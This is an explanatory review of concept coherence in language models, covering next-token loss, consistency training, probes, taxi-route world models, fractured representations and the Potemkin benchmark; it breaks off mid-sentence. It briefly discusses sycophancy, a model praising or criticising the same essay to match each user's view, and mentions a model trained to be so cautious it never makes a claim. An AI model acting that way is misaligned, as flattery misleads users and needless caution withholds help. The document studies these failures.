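# Concept coherence in language models: next-token training, multi-task training and consistency losses

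## Concepts, coherence and how language models are trained

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Concept coherence means using a concept in compatible ways across contexts, such as defining it, recognizing it, producing examples of it and drawing inferences from it. Language models do not always do this. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that broke it. Exams can be short because a person who defines a concept well can very likely also use it in these other ways, but a good definition is weaker evidence of this for a language model.

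Language models may contradict themselves partly because of how they are trained. Developers train them mainly by next-token prediction, which scores each prediction separately and never compares the answers a model gives in different contexts. Training one model on several related tasks might remove the contradictions, as might adding a term to the training loss that rewards consistency.

### What counts as a concept

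Philosophers disagree about what concepts are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) lists three main candidates: mental representations, abilities, and abstract objects such as the meanings of words. Most cognitive scientists treat concepts as mental representations. The abilities view is more convenient for testing a machine, because abilities show up in behavior. On that view, someone has the concept CAT if they can tell cats from other things and reason about cats in certain ways.

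A concept can therefore be defined operationally as what links a definition, examples, classifications and inferences. For example, the usual English form of the haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone with this concept can state the pattern, write a poem that fits it, sort other poems into haiku and non-haiku, and infer that a poem of twenty syllables does not qualify. The definition leaves open whether a model "understands" haiku in any deeper sense.

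Mancoridis and colleagues formalize the idea by defining an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns each relevant string of text 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. In these terms, a model is coherent if its definitions, examples and verdicts all fit a single f, even if that f is not f\*. The paper also distinguishes a concept such as "haiku", a rule that covers endlessly many poems, from a single fact such as Abraham Lincoln's year of birth. Many experiments still use facts because they are easier to grade. The same standard applies to facts, so a model should give the same year of birth however a user asks for it.

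A model can be coherent and still use different information about a concept in different contexts, as people do. *Concepts* (Shea, 2024), an encyclopedia article on the cognitive science, describes how people draw on typical features, remembered examples or background theory depending on the occasion, so that someone planning to hunt birds thinks about them differently from someone planning to keep one as a pet. A model can call a penguin a bird in one conversation and an odd sort of bird in another, but it contradicts itself if it calls a penguin a bird in one and a mammal in the other.

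### Coherence is separate from accuracy

A model can be perfectly coherent and still wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues imagine a person who believes haiku have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern and therefore gets every haiku wrong in the same way. The table shows how this example applies to a model that first defines a haiku and then writes one.

| | Right, at least in part | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Coherent** | Defines a haiku as 5-7-5 and writes a 5-7-5 poem | Defines a haiku as 5-8-5 and writes a 5-8-5 poem |
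| **Incoherent** | Defines a haiku as 5-7-5 and writes a 5-8-5 poem | Defines a haiku as 5-8-5 and writes a 6-6-6 poem |

An incoherent model must give some wrong answers, because two contradictory answers cannot both be true. So a model must be coherent to be right in every context, but it can be coherent and still be wrong.

Researchers have measured consistency and accuracy separately for some years. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) uses 328 sentence patterns covering 38 relations, with several wordings for each relation. A model that completes "*Seinfeld* originally aired on" with NBC and "*Seinfeld* premiered on" with ABC contradicts itself. The paper measures consistency as the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. A trivial baseline that always gives the most common answer for a relation, whatever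 the subject, was 100 percent consistent and 23.1 percent accurate. BERT-large, a Google model, was right on 48.1 percent of facts with the standard wording, but on only 29.5 percent with every wording. BERT learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so this kind of inconsistency is not limited to next-token training. However, BERT's loss also scores each word separately.

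Newer models show the same gap. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, discarded rewordings that changed the meaning, and tested 13 models on the rest. They switched off random sampling, so any change in an answer came from the wording. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points, but results on individual questions were much less stable. For example, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 its most common grade across wordings for each question in a benchmark of short factual questions. Its accuracy was only 2.3 points lower than with the original wordings, but its grade changed on 21.8 percent of the questions. Gains on some questions offset most of the losses on others. All 13 models predate the current generation, so the percentages may not hold for the newest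 ones, but an average can hide this instability in any model.

More consistent models are not always more accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.51 between consistency and accuracy among smaller models, where the weaker ones tended to repeat the same wrong answer. The most accurate models in that comparison, however, were also among the most consistent. Evaluating a remedy for incoherence therefore requires checking both whether a model's answers agree and whether they are correct.

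### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, explains that training software creates the prediction targets by shifting the token sequence by one position. If the sentence "A haiku has three lines" makes five tokens, the model is trained to predict "haiku" from "A", "has" from "A haiku", and so on, for a total of four predictions. The targets come from the text itself, so no one needs to label the data.

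At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss then measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of predictions, and the logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats. If the model gives "lines" a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.693 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.605. The average over these two cases is 2.649. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to lower the average loss. Even a reduction of 0.1 nats raises the geometric mean of the correct tokens' probabilities by about 10.5 percent.

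Each term in this sum depends on one prediction in one context, so the objective is pointwise, meaning that it scores each output separately and never compares outputs given to different inputs.

During training, a language model always sees the real preceding text, even where it would have predicted something different. When it generates text, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can accumulate. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) insist on this distinction in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, and it matters for diagnosing errors. If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of error, a 200-token answer has about an 87 percent chance of containing at least one. A contradiction in a long answer may therefore come from an error during generation, and does not by itself prove that the model learned two incompatible versions of a concept. Short answers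 and direct measurements of probability are better evidence of whether it did.

Developers usually train a model in stages. Pretraining applies next-token prediction to a very large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions with good answers, and often counts only the answer tokens in the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and each one receives a reward, which may come from human ratings or an automatic check. Training then raises the probability of answers that earn high rewards. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write out the standard objectives for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and point out that both are sums over single inputs, so these later stages are pointwise, like pretraining, unless a developer adds something to them.

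### Looking inside a model

Researchers cannot tell from behavior alone whether a model stores a concept once or several times, so they examine its representations. A network processes text in successive layers, and each layer turns every token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. This vector is the model's representation of the token in its context.

The usual way to compare two representations is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

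cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Their lengths don't affect it, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, use this measure on models that learn from the same kind of text in several artificial codes. They give a model the same passage in two codes and compare the vectors from a middle layer. High similarity suggests that the model treats the two versions as the same content, provided that unrelated passages score lower.

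A linear probe tests whether the vectors contain a particular piece of information. It is a simple predictor, a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, which a researcher trains separately while leaving the model unchanged. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). *LPASS* (2025) describes a typical use, in which a researcher places a probe after each layer and has it predict something simple, such as the number of lines in a piece of code, to see where the network holds that information. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trains models on geometric questions about cities that appear only as code numbers, then uses probes to test whether the cities' coordinates, which the models never saw, can be read off the vectors. Park warns that a probe finds only what the researcher trained it to find. A probe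 also cannot show that the model uses the information when it answers.

Researchers can shape representations as well as measure them, for example with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the representations of matching items and pushes apart those of non-matching items. In Howe and Wingate's version, the loss compares the vector of a passage in one code with those of 32 candidates: the same passage in another code and 31 different passages. The loss is lower when the matching candidate stands out more clearly. If all 32 are equally similar, the match gets a probability of 1/32 and the loss is about 3.47 nats. Without the non-matching passages, a model could minimize the loss by giving every text the same vector.

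### Auxiliary losses and multi-task training

Developers seldom use a contrastive loss alone, because it does not teach a model to predict text. They add it to the main loss as an auxiliary loss:

total loss = main loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The weight λ sets how much the auxiliary term counts. At zero the term has no effect, and at a very high value it can outweigh the main task. Howe and Wingate tried values from 0.1 to 10 and settled on 1. An auxiliary term can act on the model's internal vectors, as theirs does, or on its outputs.

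Consistency training rewards a model for being consistent across related inputs, samples or internal states. Pres and colleagues propose a general form of it for outputs. A consistency function, φ, takes several inputs and the model's answers to them, and scores how well the answers fit together, for instance 0 if they are compatible and −1 if they are not. The model is then trained to raise the average score, weighted by λ, along with the main objective. If a model's answers to two wordings of a question agree 70 percent of the time, the average φ is −0.3, and with λ at 0.5 the penalty is 0.15. Unlike cross-entropy, this term compares answers across inputs.

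The rule in this example doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. Two answers of ABC for *Seinfeld* score as well as two answers of NBC. The baseline of Elazar and colleagues, which gives one answer per relation, would get a perfect score. This is a degenerate solution, meaning one that satisfies a consistency loss without being useful or correct. Pres and colleagues mention another, a model so cautious that it never makes a claim it could contradict. They advise keeping an ordinary training objective alongside the consistency term, or at least stopping the model from drifting far from its earlier behavior. Theirs is a position paper, so the advice rests on argument and on earlier work by others. They leave open when consistency makes a model more reliable and when it only makes it rigid.

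Multi-task training teaches one model several tasks that draw on the same underlying facts or concepts, and it can leave the loss unchanged. Park's models, for example, learn to compute distances between cities, angles, areas and other quantities that all depend on where the cities are. Unlike an auxiliary consistency loss, their loss doesn't directly reward agreement between the tasks. The hope is that training will find one shared map more easily than a separate store of facts for each task.

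### Two meanings of self-consistency

The word "self-consistency" has an older meaning that is easy to confuse with consistency training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used it for a way of choosing an answer. They gave a model the same question many times, with some randomness so that its chains of reasoning differed, and took the most common final answer. If 24 of 40 attempts end in 18, the method returns 18. With 40 attempts per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school math problems from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

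That procedure does not train the model, and it takes a separate vote on each question. If a clear majority of the model's answers were NBC for one wording of the *Seinfeld* question and ABC for another, the procedure would not detect the conflict.

In the newer sense, which Pres and colleagues adopt, self-consistency is a training goal that concerns relations between answers to different inputs, which need not be rewordings of each other. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model so that the rules it states about its own behavior correctly predict what it does. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives "coherence" a competing technical meaning, the joint likelihood of a model's behaviors, which depends on probabilities and not on a judgment that two uses of a concept are compatible.

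## Whether the next-token loss rewards consistent use of a concept

The case against pointwise training starts from what its formulas leave out. Pres and colleagues make this case in detail.

### No term compares two answers

The standard training objectives, as noted above, are sums over separate inputs. In pretraining and fine-tuning, developers maximize

Σ log p(y | x)

where x is a context and y is the text that should follow it. In reinforcement learning they maximize

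Σ E[reward(x, ŷ)]

where ŷ is an answer that the model generates for x, and E is the average over such answers. The reward function may be elaborate, but it takes one input and one answer.

No one can tell from a single answer whether a model is coherent. Pres and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what the user seems to believe. A model's praise for an essay the user likes may be fair. The sycophancy is visible only if the model criticizes the same essay for a user who dislikes it. Both objectives score the two reviews separately, so neither has a term for the difference between them.

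Pres and colleagues also argue that remedies such as curated data and better prompts are unlikely to work while developers judge each answer separately. The formulas don't imply this. A teacher who marks exam questions one at a time gives no marks for consistency, but students who know the subject still answer consistently. Pres and colleagues accept that pointwise training may produce consistency at scale if the process that generates the data is regular enough, the model is expressive enough and the data cover enough cases. They doubt the last condition most, because developers have probably used nearly all the easily obtained text and the inconsistencies persist.

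### Two questions about one fact

Suppose the training data contain the questions "Is a penguin a bird?" and "Do penguins count as birds?", each followed by "yes". If a model gives "yes" the probabilities p₁ and p₂, its total loss on the two answers is

−ln p₁ − ln p₂ = −ln(p₁ × p₂)

The loss depends only on the product of the two probabilities that a model assigns to "yes". A model that assigns 0.6 and 0.6 has the same loss, 1.02, as a model that assigns 0.9 and 0.4, because both products are 0.36. But if each model gives its likelier answer, the first answers "yes" twice, while the second answers "yes" and then "no".

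A penalty of λ(p₁ − p₂)² separates the two. The table shows its effect with λ = 1 and also includes a "wrong" model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 for both questions.

| Model | p₁ | p₂ | Cross-entropy | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Uneven | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.25 | 1.27 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

The wrong model incurs no consistency penalty. Its cross-entropy is high only because the training data include the right answers. Pres and colleagues consider it an advantage that developers can often apply a consistency term without an external source of truth. But on questions without known answers, this penalty does not favor the even model over the wrong one.

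The penalty can also make a correct answer less likely, because it lowers the higher probability as well as raising the lower one. In the uneven model, cross-entropy pushes p₁ up with a force of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and the penalty pushes it down with a force of λ. If λ is above about 1.1, training at first lowers p₁, even though the model already had that answer right.

Enforcing more relations between questions would rule out some degenerate solutions. A developer could add "Is it false that a penguin is a bird?" and require the probability of "yes" to be 1 − p₁. A model that answers "no" to everything would then fail. A model with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 would still pass, because its answers are consistent with each other even though they are wrong about penguins.

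### Three ways to train for agreement

To add the missing comparison, Pres and colleagues would train the model to raise the average value of φ, the consistency function:

E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

φ pairs a relation between inputs with a relation between answers. For example, questions with the same meaning should get equivalent answers.

They argue that such rules are often easier to write than a full description of the right behavior, but the rules must still be written carefully. One of their example rules requires a model to give opposite verdicts on any two contradictory statements. Taken literally, this rule would penalize a model for correctly rejecting both "penguins are mammals" and "penguins are fish".

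The paper gives three ways to use φ. One is a hard constraint, which limits the choice to parameters that satisfy the consistency rule exactly and, among those, favors the ones that do best on the ordinary objective. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters in small steps, generally cannot enforce such a constraint. Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and apply the rule when it generates answers, discarding any that conflict.

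A weighted penalty adds λE[φ] to the ordinary objective. Developers can optimize it with reinforcement learning, using φ as the reward. Because φ is computed from the answers and not their probabilities, it ranks the penguin models differently. If each model samples its answers from its probabilities, the two answers disagree 48 percent of the time for the even model, 58 percent for the uneven model and 18 percent for the wrong model, so the wrong model gets the best score.

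Posterior regularization finds the distribution of answers that satisfies the rule and is closest to the model's current one, then moves the model toward it. In practice, developers usually generate answers, keep the consistent ones and fine-tune the model on those. For the uneven model, 36 percent of answer pairs are "yes, yes" and 6 percent are "no, no". Of the consistent pairs, 86 percent are therefore "yes, yes", so fine-tuning would raise p₂ from 0.4 toward 0.86 and lower p₁ slightly. For the wrong model, the same filter would lower both probabilities from 0.1 to about 0.01. Filtering for agreement strengthens whichever answer the model already favors across the two questions, whether or not it is right.

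### Why pointwise training may still produce coherence

If the training data are correct, the loss is lowest when the model gives every right answer a probability of 1, and such a model cannot contradict itself. Before the model reaches that point, the loss also favors even performance, because its gradient is steepest for the right answers with the lowest probabilities. In the uneven model, the cross-entropy gradient has a magnitude of 2.5 for p₂, more than twice that for p₁. The uneven model's probabilities average 0.65 and its loss is 1.02, while a model with 0.65 for both questions would have a loss of 0.86.

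The way a network stores information may make its answers more consistent too. The same parameters produce both answers, so training on one question can improve the answer to the other. A model with limited capacity also saves room by storing a fact once and using it for both.

These arguments assume that the training data are consistent. If the texts that contain one question answer "yes" 90 percent of the time and the texts that contain the other do so 40 percent of the time, a model that reproduces this difference has the lowest possible loss. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how small models handle contradictory data. The training text included each of 5,000 mathematics problems twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the total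 probability it assigned to the candidate solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59 percent, and smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the share was 48.8 percent, so the model did not favor the correct solution.

That pattern fits the idea that models with limited capacity favor simple explanations, because a model can learn a rule but has to memorize random errors one by one. Yet when Krestnikov made the false rules more complicated, the correct solution's share did not rise. Models did slightly prefer correct solutions to those produced by another simple false rule, which corrupted only one step of each solution. The experiments therefore do not establish why models prefer correct answers when they do.

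### What the theory assumes

Some mathematical work suggests that next-token prediction can recover the concepts behind a text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as a topic or a sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model's representation of a context x is approximately

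f(x) ≈ A × [log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket lists the log probability of each possible combination of concepts, c, given the context. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every context, so the model encodes a concept the same way wherever it appears, although no term in the loss requires this. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theorem, both in simulations and in three families of language models.

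Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, use a simpler model in which every concept is either on or off. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" implies that the next word is royal but doesn't determine its gender, so the word could be "king" or "queen". Jiang and colleagues show that the next-token loss and gradient descent together tend to give each concept one direction in representation space. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" therefore points in roughly the same direction as the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

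The table lists the main conditions behind these results and how well they hold for a real language model.

| Condition | Assumed by | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions match the true next-token probabilities, thanks to enough data, an expressive model and successful training | Liu and colleagues | Only approximately true |
| The vectors for different tokens vary enough to span the representation space | Liu and colleagues | Easy to meet, since models have far more tokens than dimensions |
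| The text nearly determines the concepts behind it | Liu and colleagues (context and next token together); Jiang and colleagues (next token alone, and exactly) | Often false for a single token such as "the"; more plausible with the context |
| Switching between certain tokens changes the probabilities of concepts only slightly | Liu and colleagues | Plausible but hard to check |
| Training includes every combination of concepts and every context | Jiang and colleagues | False |
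| The odds of a concept are the same in every context that leaves it open, or gradient descent works on a simplified problem with fixed context vectors | Jiang and colleagues | The equal odds are rare, and real training changes all the vectors |

Two of these failures bear most directly on coherence. One is that real models only approximate the true probabilities. *All or None* (2024) extends earlier proofs that two models with exactly the same next-token probabilities have equivalent representations, up to a linear transformation. But Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly identical probabilities do not guarantee this equivalence. They construct pairs of models that favor the same token in every context but arrange their vectors differently. As the token vectors grow longer, both models give the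 favored token a probability close to 1, so their probabilities become nearly identical while the arrangements stay different.

Two models can therefore get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss and still have very different representations. Nielsen and colleagues found similar differences between real image classifiers that performed about equally well. In tests on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so increasing model size may reduce the differences. Their work shows that a low loss alone cannot guarantee a particular internal organization. Because it compares separate models, it does not show that one model stores a concept twice.

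The other failure is that rare contexts barely affect the average loss. If a context accounts for one in 10,000 predictions and the model gives the right token a probability of only 0.01 there, the average loss rises by less than 0.0005 nats. A model can therefore be close to the best possible loss and still use a concept wrongly in many unusual contexts.

### Legal turns without a reliable map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines the same gap between perfect and nearly perfect prediction. It considers worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps, and proves that a model whose next-token predictions always follow the rules has recovered the whole system.

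They give a counterexample to show that a model can be right almost all the time without tracking the state of the game. In their version of Connect Four, players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are seldom full.

For a realistic test, the researchers turned records of taxi rides in Manhattan into sequences of tokens. Each sequence listed the origin and destination, then the turns, such as "N" or "SW". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained models by next-token prediction on three kinds of route between intersections: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and random walks.

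The models did very well by ordinary measures. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100 percent of the time, and 97 percent of the shortest-path model's routes were true shortest paths. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection from the models' vectors in more than 90 percent of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then tested coherence directly by checking whether the model allowed the same continuations after two routes that reached the same intersection with the same destination. A model with a coherent concept of the intersection would, because the place is the same however the taxi got there. They also checked whether the model allowed different continuations from different places. Finally, they made the model choose a route while forcing it to take random but legal detours.

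| Training routes | Same continuations from the same place | Differences between places recognized | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Each detour percentage is the chance of a detour at each turn. Without detours, all three models produced valid routes at least 96 percent of the time. A 1 percent chance of a detour made about a third of the shortest-path model's routes invalid.

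The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone do not explain the strange streets.

Off-the-shelf language models showed a similar gap on puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored 0.21 for consistency. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones.

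Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was far from recovering the true map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same model. They could identify 99.6 percent of intersections from its vectors with at least 90 percent accuracy. They also showed that the model used this map, by editing the vectors to change the taxi's encoded position to another intersection next to its destination. For 94 percent of the intersections they could test, the model then chose the right turn from the new position more than half the time.

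The random-walk model's errors came from confusing the taxi's current intersection with another one. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in a small part of its representation space. The signal for the current intersection weakens on long rides that are still far from their destination, which are rare in training. Another intersection's signal can then dominate, and the model makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Strengthening the correct signal raised the model's score for consistent continuations from 0.52 to 0.69. The researchers also examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place. The model correctly identified the shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that failed the consistency test, so contradictory behavior does not prove that a representation is fragmented.

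The other two models did have poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1 percent in the one trained on altered shortest paths. That second model has the same size, design and next-token loss as the random-walk model, so this loss can produce an accurate shared map or a poor one, depending on the data. The random walks were more varied and contained almost three times as much text, and the comparison does not show which difference mattered more.

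A different loss may still help. In smaller models trained on random walks, Beckmann and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards a model for predicting its own next internal state. The share of streets they could recover rose from 81.9 to 94.8 percent, but the score for consistent continuations rose only from 0.52 to 0.56. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tries predicting several tokens at once on the shortest-path data.

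### The same image from two different networks

Good outputs can also come from a badly organized network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks trained on a fixed objective tend to split one concept into several disconnected pieces (fracture) and mix up abilities that should be independent (entanglement). For example, a network might count bricks and apples by separate mechanisms, and the kind of object might interfere with the counting.

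Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single image. Such a network takes the position of a pixel and returns its color. Researchers can display what each internal unit does for every possible input, which is impossible for a language model because it has far too many of them. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network to draw the same skull, using the same architecture but starting from new random parameters.

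The two images look identical, but the networks produce them differently. The bred network represents the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and uses it for both sides. The trained network builds the image from an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing one parameter of the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while similar changes to the trained network distort the image in meaningless ways. The difference also appeared with two other Picbreeder images and with a more common type of artificial neuron. It remained when the researchers analyzed combinations of units, so it probably doesn't result just from looking at units one at a time.

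The experiment shows that correct outputs do not guarantee a unified representation, but it does not identify the cause. The bred network differed in its history as well as its training method. Its ancestors produced symmetrical images long before they produced skulls, and later images inherited the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues also cite earlier work that used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to reproduce fixed target images without human choices. The resulting networks were larger and more complicated than the bred originals, which suggests that pursuing a fixed target may matter more than gradient descent does.

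Applying these results to language models is a large extrapolation. The skull networks learn colors instead of text, each from a single image. A language model is trained on many examples of the same concept, so it benefits more from learning what they share. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might lead a network to a unified concept of symmetry, and that other architectures might help, but they tested neither.

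Kumar and colleagues' own evidence from language models is behavioral and slight. GPT-3 correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but gave ten as the total of three chickens, two ducks and four geese every time. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence, again with three attempts at each. The word task is also harder because the new words have to fit together grammatically. Kumar and colleagues also cite studies that looked inside language models and found them doing arithmetic with many rules of thumb, each for a limited range of numbers. These studies are closer to direct evidence of fracture, but they concern only one skill.

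GPT-4 no longer makes the counting mistake. It may have learned a single way of adding up objects of any kind, or it may have seen enough examples to get each kind right separately. Its correct answers are consistent with both explanations, just as either network could have produced the finished skull.

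## Models that define a concept correctly and misapply it

Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to fill in the missing word in a four-line poem so that it followed an ABAB rhyme scheme. GPT-4o could explain that in this scheme the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. The first line ended in "out", so the missing word at the end of the third line had to rhyme with it. GPT-4o chose "soft", but when the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

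A person who knew the rule, and knew that these words don't rhyme, would hardly pick "soft". The researchers call such a failure a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it passes the questions that would show understanding in a person but gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

### Why a short exam can work for people

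No exam can ask about every possible haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions are enough for people because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways, and a good exam rules those out. Their framework makes the argument precise. F_h is the set of interpretations that a person might have of a concept, including the correct one, f\*. As before, each interpretation f marks a string x as valid (1) or invalid (0). A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, that only the correct interpretation in F_h gets entirely right:

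if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose people held only three views of the haiku: that its lines have five, seven and five syllables, that they have five, eight and five, or that any three-line poem is a haiku. A single 5-8-5 poem would then be a keystone, because both mistaken views accept it and anyone who rejects it must hold the correct view.

A model might apply a fourth rule, for example that any three-line poem is a haiku unless one of its lines has eight syllables. It would reject the 5-8-5 poem and pass the exam, but it would also accept a 6-6-6 poem.

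F_h and F_l are the sets of interpretations of a concept that people and language models, respectively, might have. Keystones are valid tests for models when F_l = F_h. An exam also stays reliable if models have only some of the misunderstandings that people have, and it fails only if models have misunderstandings that people never have.

Many benchmarks for language models come from exams for people, such as school and medical exams. A high score predicts a high score on more questions of the same kind, but it predicts correct use of the concept in other tasks only if the model has no such nonhuman misunderstandings. The framework cannot show whether models have them. Its claim about people is also an assumption, which the paper supports with examples rather than data on the mistakes people make.

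### Thirty-two concepts and four tasks

To look for potemkins, the researchers built a benchmark of 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the paradox; 9 ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They tested seven models: Meta's Llama 3.3, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

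Each model first defined every concept. The researchers graded these definitions themselves and accepted 211 of 224 (94.2 percent). They treated a correct definition as the keystone, then gave the models three tasks that required using the concept.

In the classification task, a model decided whether an example was a true instance of a concept. Each literary technique and each idea from game theory had ten examples, half of them true. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took the rest from poetry competitions too recent to be in the models' training data. Doctoral students in economics wrote the games. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed each of two biases.

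In the generation task, a model produced an example of a concept under extra constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model changed an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku or adding a line of dialogue to remove a bias from a Reddit post.

The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. The researchers doubled only the classification rate, where guessing gives the right answer half the time, so that a score of 1 means no better than chance. The table gives the published classification score beside the plain error rates for all three tasks.

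| Model | Classification score | Classification errors | Generation errors | Editing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.49 | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All models | 0.55 | 28% | 40% | 40% |
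| Random guessing | 1.00 | 50% | no fixed rate | no fixed rate |

The conference proceedings version gives the overall classification score as 0.44, but the seven models' scores average 0.55, which is the figure in the preprint.

Every model therefore misused concepts it could define, but failure rates differed widely between domains, which the overall rates don't show. Gemini and Qwen2-VL failed every generation question in game theory, while Claude failed none about psychological biases. These extremes are based on very few answers, because each model generated only one example per concept. About 80 percent of the editing answers came from game theory, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that domain.

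DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9 percent of the game theory examples and 41 percent of the bias examples. Some of the bias errors may be disagreements with the psychologists, whose labels were decided by a majority vote of three. It is partly a matter of opinion whether a stranger's post shows "naive cynicism", the tendency to assume that others are more selfish than oneself.

Other failures are unambiguous. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then gave 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Qwen2-VL defined the sunk cost fallacy as continuing with something only because of what one has already invested. But to make a post show it, the model added a line in which the writer refuses to waste any more time arguing, which is close to the opposite.

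### A model as the judge of its own examples

A model's error on the benchmark could come from a stable but wrong concept or from conflicting versions of the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues designed a second test to distinguish the two. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether its text was an example. Other researchers have since trained models for this kind of agreement between what they generate and how they judge it.

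The score needs no correct answers from outside. It is

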